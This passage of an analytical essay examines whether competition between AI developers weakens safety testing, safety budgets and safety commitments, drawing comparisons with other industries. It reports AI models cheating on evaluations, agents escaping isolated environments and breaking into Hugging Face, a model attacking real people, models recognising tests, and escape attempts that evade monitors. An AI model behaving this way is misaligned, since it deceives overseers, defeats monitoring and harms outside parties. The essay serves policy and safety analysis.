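| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days (AISI) | System card | Testing began 11 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days (AISI); a week (CAISI) | System card | Apollo gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days (SecureBio) | System card | SecureBio tested only for biological risks |

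The drop from GPT-4 to o1 is large, but the figures measure different things. The months reported for GPT-4 cover a whole programme in which many experts tested the model, while most later figures count the days one organisation had with one version. The list also leaves out every model whose testing time nobody published.

Testing time has not declined steadily since September 2024. METR had a week with GPT-4.5, two or three weeks with o3 and o4-mini in the same month as the Financial Times report, and three weeks with GPT-5. Anthropic's record looks worse, since AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 but three working days with Opus 4.6. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. Only GPT-5 came close to that among the models in the table released since the start of 2025.

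None of the passages that miclchen quotes attributes the length of a test to competition, and tests may be short for other reasons. OpenAI released or gave outside testers at least five models between August 2025 and September 2026, about one a quarter. Testing each for six months would usually have meant testing two at once. A model that differs little from its predecessor may also need less testing, because testers can reuse their methods and focus on what changed. But companies may release models this often because their rivals do, in which case competition would still be the underlying cause.

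Competition probably explains part of the reduction in testing time at OpenAI, given what people close to the tests told the Financial Times, but how large a part is unknown.

### A shorter test or a worse one

A short test can be better than a long one. OpenAI recruited experts to probe GPT-4 "qualitatively", largely by trying things out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether the model respects restrictions, deceives users, contacts other agents without permission, evades monitoring or pretends to be aligned. One test simulates how the model would behave in OpenAI's own coding work. Computers can run many such tests at once, so a day of testing in 2026 may cover far more situations than a day in 2023.

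More testing helps only if the results are reliable. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success (METR, 2026). METR considered none of the three reliable. Another month of the same tests would have reduced the statistical error without settling how to count the cheating. The problem extends beyond one company, since AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability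 evaluations.

Testers may also receive a version that differs from the one the company eventually uses, so even a long and careful test could miss dangerous abilities. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that AISI's first review of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview covered an early version that was substantially less capable than the final one.

Access to information can matter as much as time. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, and OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company. METR found this partly reassuring, because a company that notices and reports minor misbehaviour would probably also notice worse misbehaviour. But OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

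Companies also have to decide what result would make them hold a model back. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later Anthropic model, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then judges by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but he wants to know in advance what score on the biology tests would trigger stricter rules. Without such a standard, a company under pressure could run every test and still rationalize a release.

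### Models at work before testing ends

Developers also run new models internally before releasing them. Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that these models haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports Chan's view that missing safeguards may have contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

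The largest documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face that worries Amodei. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including a research model it never meant to release. The AI agents were supposed to work separately, in isolated environments, but they got out, shared information on an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported, when OpenAI disclosed its involvement, that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

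About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, another team found evidence of the same activity after an automated alert.
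- On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security investigation because the agents had caused an outage. It made repairs and restarted the tests within days.
- On 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not work out what was happening for another week.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers' models, because it wanted to see what the models could do without them. Its system for monitoring the models' reasoning already covered most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a test built after the incident, the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

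A longer testing period would not have prevented this, because the testing itself caused the harm, and each extra week under the same conditions would have given the agents more time to do damage. OpenAI lacked monitoring and a habit of acting on warnings. Competition could explain part of this missing safety work, since a company in less of a hurry might have investigated for longer before restarting the tests in July. OpenAI blames the model's training, the missing safeguards and poor handling of early warnings. It doesn't mention competition, but it would have little reason to say so if it had been rushing.

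A similar incident at AISI suggests that competition isn't necessary for such failures. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with AISI's test. AISI is part of the British government and sells no products, so it had nothing to gain by being careless, though it may have to work quickly to keep up with companies' release dates. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests to improve security and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Any model released during the pause missed those tests for a reason unrelated to racing.

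OpenAI's later actions are evidence against the simplest account of racing, in which no company slows down unless its rivals do. It paused a type of training for its latest models and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold, and OpenAI described the cost and delays as significant. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also paused a pre-release model after a separate escape, which it described the day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. In September, after yet another escape, it paused training again. But all these pauses followed escapes, and some also followed public embarrassment, so they don't show that OpenAI would stop for a danger that had not yet done visible harm.

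The investigation was itself hurried. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI did not give them access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. They relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. This let them do in a week what would otherwise have taken months, but Chan called the AI tools "super, super unreliable".

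### The model Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because it considered the model too good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. So competition does not always force companies to release their best models as soon as they can.

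The restriction also allowed more testing before the public could use the model. About a month later, AISI tested a newer version, which completed both of the institute's simulated hacking exercises. No model had finished the harder one before, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* is more sceptical. It describes calling a model "too dangerous" to release as a PR tactic that OpenAI had already used with its early model GPT-2. The publicity may well have been valuable, but the stated danger could still be real. Anthropic may also have found it easier to wait because it was ahead, like a leader with a large lead in the 2013 model. A company with a rival days behind it might not have waited.

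The case is weaker evidence about misalignment than it first appears, because Anthropic was mainly worried about what people would do with the model, and withholding it from the public does little to stop a misaligned model from causing harm inside Anthropic or one of its partners. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up its work on reducing risks to keep them low. So Anthropic was already using a model whose risks were growing faster than it wanted.

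### When models suspect a test

Longer tests are less useful if a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

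*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audit, which counts only cases where a model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Researchers checked for this connection using tools that read the model's internal activity. They found it in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the model act better or worse.

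*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model that wrongly believes it is in a test may therefore do real damage, so bad behaviour in a test is a warning even if the model seems to know it is being tested, and is more informative than good behaviour.

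Models are also getting better at hiding what they do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In a simulated environment with weak defences, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

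An invented example shows how test awareness changes the value of time. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, and each day of testing has a 10% chance of revealing it. The chance of finding the fault within t days is

1 − 0.9^t

or 52% in one week and 95% in four. Now suppose that half of such faults never show up in tests, because the model recognises the tests and behaves well. The chances fall to 26% and 47%, and no amount of time can raise them above 50%.

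If one model in a hundred had a fault that would cause a catastrophe after release, and the developer fixed every fault it found, cutting the tests from four weeks to one would add 0.43 percentage points of risk per model without test awareness and 0.21 points with it. Test awareness halves the added risk only because it makes the tests worse at finding faults. It raises the risk that remains after four weeks of tests from 0.05% to 0.53%.

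Some extra time would still help, because better tests take time to design. Apollo did not formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. METR argues that the usual pre-release tests cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, and that finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. In the invented example, one week of tests that the model could not distinguish from real use would find more faults than four weeks of tests that it could recognize.

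## Safety spending and safety promises under competition

Better safety tests take researchers' time and computing power that a company could have used to build a stronger model. If competition weakens safety efforts, the effect should appear in how companies divide their resources and in what they are willing to promise. Companies publish their safety promises but rarely disclose their budgets.

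### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got close to that amount. The team drew on the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research efforts.

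One of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. In the last case, OpenAI might have been on schedule when it dissolved the team.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised computing power would have become a smaller share of the company's total. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, finds that OpenAI's spending on computing power roughly triples each year. If the company's computing capacity had grown at that rate from July 2023, a fifth of the July 2023 amount would have been 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three.

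The broken promise shows that a public commitment did not protect the team's budget, but it is weaker evidence of why. Products and safety research needed the same chips, and rivals made the products more urgent, but a company without rivals would also want revenue. Internal politics may have mattered too. Goldman notes that Sutskever seemed to disappear from view after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. A team whose leader has lost influence may lose computing power regardless of what competitors do.

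### What safety gets now

More recently, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate covers only one company for one week, uses the company's own definition of safety work, and excludes the computing power that serves customers.

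One company's July figure for safety computing is still a useful check on the formal models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* starts with 5% of all computing power going to safety and 50% to capability research, which makes safety about 9% of research computing. The company, which has a reputation for caution, was devoting a smaller share than that to safety.

The share of spending a company reports as going to safety can depend heavily on what it counts as safety work. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring required about 20% extra computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Where that full overhead applies, monitoring uses a sixth of the total computing power. A company that counted monitoring as safety work could therefore report a much larger share than one that counted only research.

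Staff numbers are vaguer. Anthropic says "hundreds" of its people work on safeguards, but the share can't be calculated without the total number of staff and a definition of safeguards work. Counting published papers would be no better, because companies choose what to publish. If fiercer competition led them to keep capability research secret while still publishing safety research, safety's share of papers would rise even if the companies did no more safety research.

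Safety spending can also rise while its share of the budget falls. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's figures, so its annual rate of spending grew about 90-fold. If safety's share of that spending had fallen from 50% to 1%, the amount spent on safety would still have nearly doubled.

Whether the total amount of safety work or its share of AI research matters more depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If it is a fixed set of scientific questions, the total matters most, and the race may have helped fund that work by attracting investors. If each stronger model brings new dangers, safety work has to keep up with capability research, so the share is a better guide.

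### OpenAI's clause about rivals

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

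Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The worry is that one careless company could loosen everyone's standards. A second developer would relax its standards because the first had, and a third could then cite both as justification.

OpenAI's reasoning is stronger for weapon design than for misalignment. If anyone can already use a rival's model to design a weapon, restricting a second model with the same ability prevents little extra harm. But each new system adds another chance of a misalignment failure. If two systems each had an independent 5% chance of escaping control disastrously, releasing both would carry a risk of nearly 10%. A rival's recklessness is therefore a weak reason to relax precautions against misalignment. The third condition might prevent OpenAI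 from relaxing them, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met.

The clause is evidence of how OpenAI expects to behave under pressure, but it does not show that the company has lowered any safeguard in response to a rival.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went further at first. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The commitment applied whatever other companies did.

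A rewrite in February 2026 removed it. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It blames a "collective action problem." If careful developers paused alone, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." This is the argument that a unilateral slowdown could increase the risk.

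An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
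- If all competitors at or near that level can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

The first commitment resembles the leader's behaviour in the 2013 model, where the leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger. None of the three commitments requires a delay in a close race with a careless rival, the case that most worries people who study races. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026). But rivals can't rely on that freedom as they could on a promise to pause. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm persuades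 others to slow down by making a convincing commitment.

### Competition or an unworkable policy?

Anthropic itself cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as causes in a statement to Business Insider, Firstpost reported. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

The company's fuller explanation, in Anthropic (2026), gives other reasons as well. The old policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached set levels of ability, but Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had reached them. Its models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not confidently claim they were safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. Government action on safety was slow, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the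 later requirements also looked impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, which describes the highest security level it defines as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Some of these reasons would remain even if Anthropic had no rivals. The tests would still be ambiguous, though Anthropic could wait for better ones. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence on the biological question, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The highest level of security would also still be out of reach, but without rivals Anthropic could stop until it was possible, as the old policy implied, and lose only time. Competition therefore doesn't explain why the requirements were hard to meet, but it helps explain why Anthropic dropped the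 promise instead of keeping it and stopping.

The timing fits both explanations. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had addressed the risks of misaligned models, so the policy changed just as it was about to become demanding. Yet Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise at least partly because of competition it expected.

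Critics focus more on the broken promise than on the reasons for it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. He finds the Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, oversimplified but not wrong. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes an initial reaction that was "rather negative", but notes that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. The policy rewrite therefore adds to the risk only to the extent that Anthropic would have kept the old promise once doing so became expensive.

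### Slowing down without the promise

On 30 November 2026, nine months after removing its commitment to pause, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to the Chinese report *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (凤凰网, 2026). Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Dropping a written promise therefore doesn't reliably predict what a company will do next, just as making one didn't in OpenAI's case.

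Part of the announcement gives a rare hint of how much competition shortens the safety delays a developer will accept. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every developer at first. Anthropic's own wait is thus about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wants for everyone. The gap may overstate the effect of competition, because Amodei presents the 14 days as a trial and because it is easy to propose a long wait that may never become law. But some of the gap probably reflects how long Anthropic thinks it can wait while rivals keep going.

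Within hours, OpenAI proposed safety principles for the whole industry. 凤凰网 quotes a sceptical commenter who thinks both companies want government protection before they have to compete with Google, open-source developers and China. A company could want that and also be right about the danger, so we can't tell from motive alone whether its proposals would reduce the risk.

### What the scorecards grade

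The Future of Life Institute regularly grades AI companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. These are some of the results:

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
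|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

Four of the eight companies with earlier grades did worse than in winter 2025, and only Meta did better. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Because companies with different policies moved in the same direction, as they would under a shared pressure, it is harder to attribute Anthropic's rewrite to problems specific to its own policy. Competition is one such pressure, but the political climate that Anthropic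 describes is another.

Among the companies, however, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the most intense competitors, get the best safety grades, and the companies further behind get the worst. In the 2013 model, too, weak teams take the risks when each team knows only its own strength. But leading companies can afford larger safety teams, and some of their founders cared about safety before the race became intense, so the ranking doesn't show how competition affected any of them.

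The grades are also a poor measure of the danger. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a secretive company can lose marks without being more dangerous. Future of Life Institute (2026) attributes OpenAI's lead in risk assessment to its broader set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. Such practices should help, but nobody knows how much a better grade lowers the chance of catastrophe.

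### People who left

Former employees know things that scorecards don't measure. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including co-founder John Schulman. When the New Yorker later asked to speak with OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," which did little to answer Leike's complaint.

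Leike's remark is the most direct testimony that commercial pressure crowded out safety work. He ran the team and knew what it had asked for, but he left after losing an argument over resources, and almost any head of a research team would want more of them. The reports about the team's computing power support his factual account, though they don't show what OpenAI would have done without rivals.

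Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached 100 million people. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. A company rarely gains when a senior researcher admits this in public, which makes the admission more credible. The admission is mainly evidence about how dangerous the work is. A developer with no competitors and no plan would also be taking this risk, though it would have less reason to continue.

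Outsiders have made similar complaints. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in November more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking the day before the company sold shares to the public. The sale raised more than $81 billion. New shareholders may add a pressure to hurry that has little to do with rivals, and anyone using later records to study competition would have to separate the two pressures.

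### Records that could settle it

The evidence so far consists of snapshots, but an effect of competition would show up as changes over time. The most useful record would be the share of each company's budget and computing power that goes to safety, measured every quarter for several years under a fixed definition, alongside the dates when rivals released stronger models. If that share repeatedly fell after a rival pulled ahead and recovered when the company regained its lead, competition would be the most likely explanation. A log of the requests from safety teams that managers refused, with the reasons, would also help.

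Even good records would not show what the company would have done without a race. Suppose its computing power grows from 100 units to 400 in a year while the share used for safety falls from 10% to 6%, so safety's allocation rises from 10 units to 24. Without rivals, the company might have attracted less investment, grown to only 200 units and kept safety's share at 10%, which would be 20 units. In that case, racing would have added 4 units to safety work and 196 to everything else.

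Computing power is the most promising place to start. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chip hours behind every task and publish the totals by type of use. They warn that companies could game a basic version of the scheme, but think stronger audits could hold the error to about 6%.

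Competition also gives companies a reason to keep such records private. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Letting auditors see the figures without publishing them would partly solve this problem.

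An agreement to slow down would be a better test than any of these records alone, because researchers could compare the same companies before and after it. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on pace. If safety's share rose well above 6% under such an agreement, the increase would be a first estimate of how much competition had reduced it.

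## Measured effects of racing in other fields

In other fields, economists have compared thousands of projects or firms that faced different levels of competition. The harms are far smaller than a misalignment catastrophe, but researchers have measured how competition affects them, whereas in the formal models that effect is only an assumption.

### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that spends another month improving its work risks losing to a rival. The quality of this work is unusually easy to measure because scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with standard scores for how detailed the data are and how well the proposed structure fits them. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these scores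 to compare 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

Competition was harder to measure, because teams respond to rivals they think they have, even if those rivals don't exist. Hill and Stein could identify races in which the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's came out, but these races included only about 8% of structures from ordinary laboratories. They therefore estimated each protein's "potential", meaning how often other scientists would probably cite the resulting paper. The estimate used only facts available beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

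Promising proteins attracted more rivals. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential had about a 10% chance of being in a race, compared with about 6% for those at the 10th percentile. Teams finished the high-potential structures two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years from collecting the data to depositing the structure. The quality of these structures was also 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

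Promising proteins might be harder to work on, which could explain the gap in quality. When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which predicts quality well, the gap shrank by only about 10%. The gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations when they compared promising and less promising proteins studied under the same lead scientist.

Hill and Stein's best check uses structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have less reason to worry about coming second. The quality of their structures fell 0.4 standard deviations less on promising proteins than the quality of other laboratories' structures did, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap. Hill and Stein prefer this figure as their estimate of the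 effect of competition, and consider it conservative because the genomics groups may compete a little too.

The main weakness is that structures known to have been in a race were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Hill and Stein argue that recorded races are a poor measure of the threat that scientists perceived. This is plausible, but it means their result depends on indirect measures of competition. Another indirect measure, based on the extra competition to study human proteins, gives a drop in quality of 0.2 standard deviations. It assumes that structures of human proteins differ in quality from others only because more teams pursue them.

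Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Those who thought it very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Random assignment rules out project difficulty as an explanation, but researchers may behave differently when their careers are at stake than they say they would in a survey.

### Regulators rushing to a deadline

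People also rush when they have no competitors. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn showed in 2008 that American drug regulators hurry to meet formal deadlines. Drug approvals also bunch at the ends of months and years and around holidays in many countries with different formal rules, which suggests that regulators are trying to meet internal targets.

A drug agency has no rival that might approve the drug first, so its haste is not racing. A single AI project with a deadline could hurry in the same way. Compared with such a project, racing would therefore reduce safety by less than the full effect of haste.

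Drug approvals may surge before a deadline because reviewers are finishing work that was nearly done, so a surge alone doesn't prove that the drugs are less safe. To find out, researchers have to follow the drugs for years and compare their safety withdrawals and new warnings with those of drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so misclassifying a few drugs could change the result.

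### Inspectors competing for customers

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price of the test. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can pass a car that should fail and hope that its owner comes back for repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. It compared garages with more rivals within 0.2 miles with those that had fewer, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage.

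Each extra rival raised the pass rate, which averaged 93%, by about 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, that is roughly one more pass for every 100 cars that should have failed.

Bennett and colleagues give two good reasons to think that stations with many neighbours passed more cars because of cheating, rather than for innocent reasons such as better mechanics. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. The effect also appeared only in cars built before 2001, for which the testing rules made cheating easier. But the researchers inferred the cheating from pass rates rather than observing it. Owners also choose where to open stations, so busy areas may differ from quiet ones in ways that were not measured.

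Competition had a much larger effect in Chile. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles. When the government let a new competitor into a local market, the chance that a car passed its whole inspection at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose by about 5 points from 90%, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. Air pollution in these markets rose by about 20%.

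The increase was largest where a single firm had been testing every car, and further competitors added little. This could explain why the effect in New York is so small, since most stations there already had competition. For the same reason, the New York data provide little evidence about what would happen without competition. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete.

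Growth in the number of vehicles could explain part of the 20% in the Chilean study. The government mostly added competitors where that number was already growing, and more vehicles would also mean more pollution. Barahona and colleagues compared results before and after each new competitor arrived, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule out an effect from growth that sped up at about the same time.

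These studies measure competition among inspectors, not car makers. If their results carried over to AI developers, reducing the number of leading developers from five to four would achieve little, and most of the gain would come from having only one. But the closest equivalent in AI would be a market in safety certificates, with developers choosing which auditor to pay. Those auditors would have a reason to be lenient even if the developers were not racing each other. Barahona and colleagues suggest giving each local market to one firm, or assigning drivers to stations and making them pay to switch. A regulator could assign auditors to AI companies in a similar way.

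### Airlines under pressure

Aviation is a useful test of whether competition still does harm when failure badly hurts the company responsible, because an airline that neglects safety may lose planes, passengers and its reputation. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its profits from the year before, so that the cost of those accidents could not explain low profits.

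Less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. Their rates of less serious incidents were higher too, though those figures are less reliable because a careful airline may report more incidents. Low profits are only a rough sign of competition, since an airline can lose money through bad management or expensive fuel. Accidents were rare, at about three per million departures in the 1980s, so Rose's study had limited statistical power. Earlier studies with less data had found little connection between finances and accidents, and industry-wide figures from 1955 to 1986 give no evidence that profits affected safety.

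According to BYU, the university that produced it, a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their results were far above or far below their financial targets. Each 10% gap between the result and the target went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. On these figures, an airline is most dangerous when it has nearly reached its target. Near ties are dangerous in the 2013 model of an AI race for a similar reason, because a small saving on safety may be enough to succeed.

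A more direct test came when the United States began letting airlines set their own fares and enter new routes. Shughart expected this to cause more deaths, but data on scheduled domestic flights from 1972 to 1986 did not support this. In a review, the Cato Institute, a think tank, reported that accident rates from 1978 to 1986 were close to the earlier trend or slightly below it, and used this evidence to argue for further deregulation. Federal safety rules stayed in force throughout, so the result may show that competition is fairly safe when a regulator sets minimum standards.

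Using data from 1995 to 2018, Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, found that passengers in airline accidents suffered less injury when the industry was less competitive. Sleiman attributes this partly to airlines spending some of their extra profits on safety. However, the finding concerns the severity of injuries, which competition could affect differently from the frequency of accidents. Together, the airline studies leave it unclear whether competition improves or worsens safety, and any effect on accident rates was too small to detect against the long decline in accidents.

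### What these effects would do to a 10% risk

To put these results on the same scale as the racing penalty, suppose for illustration that the probability of a misalignment catastrophe without racing is 10%. The conversions below are also assumptions.

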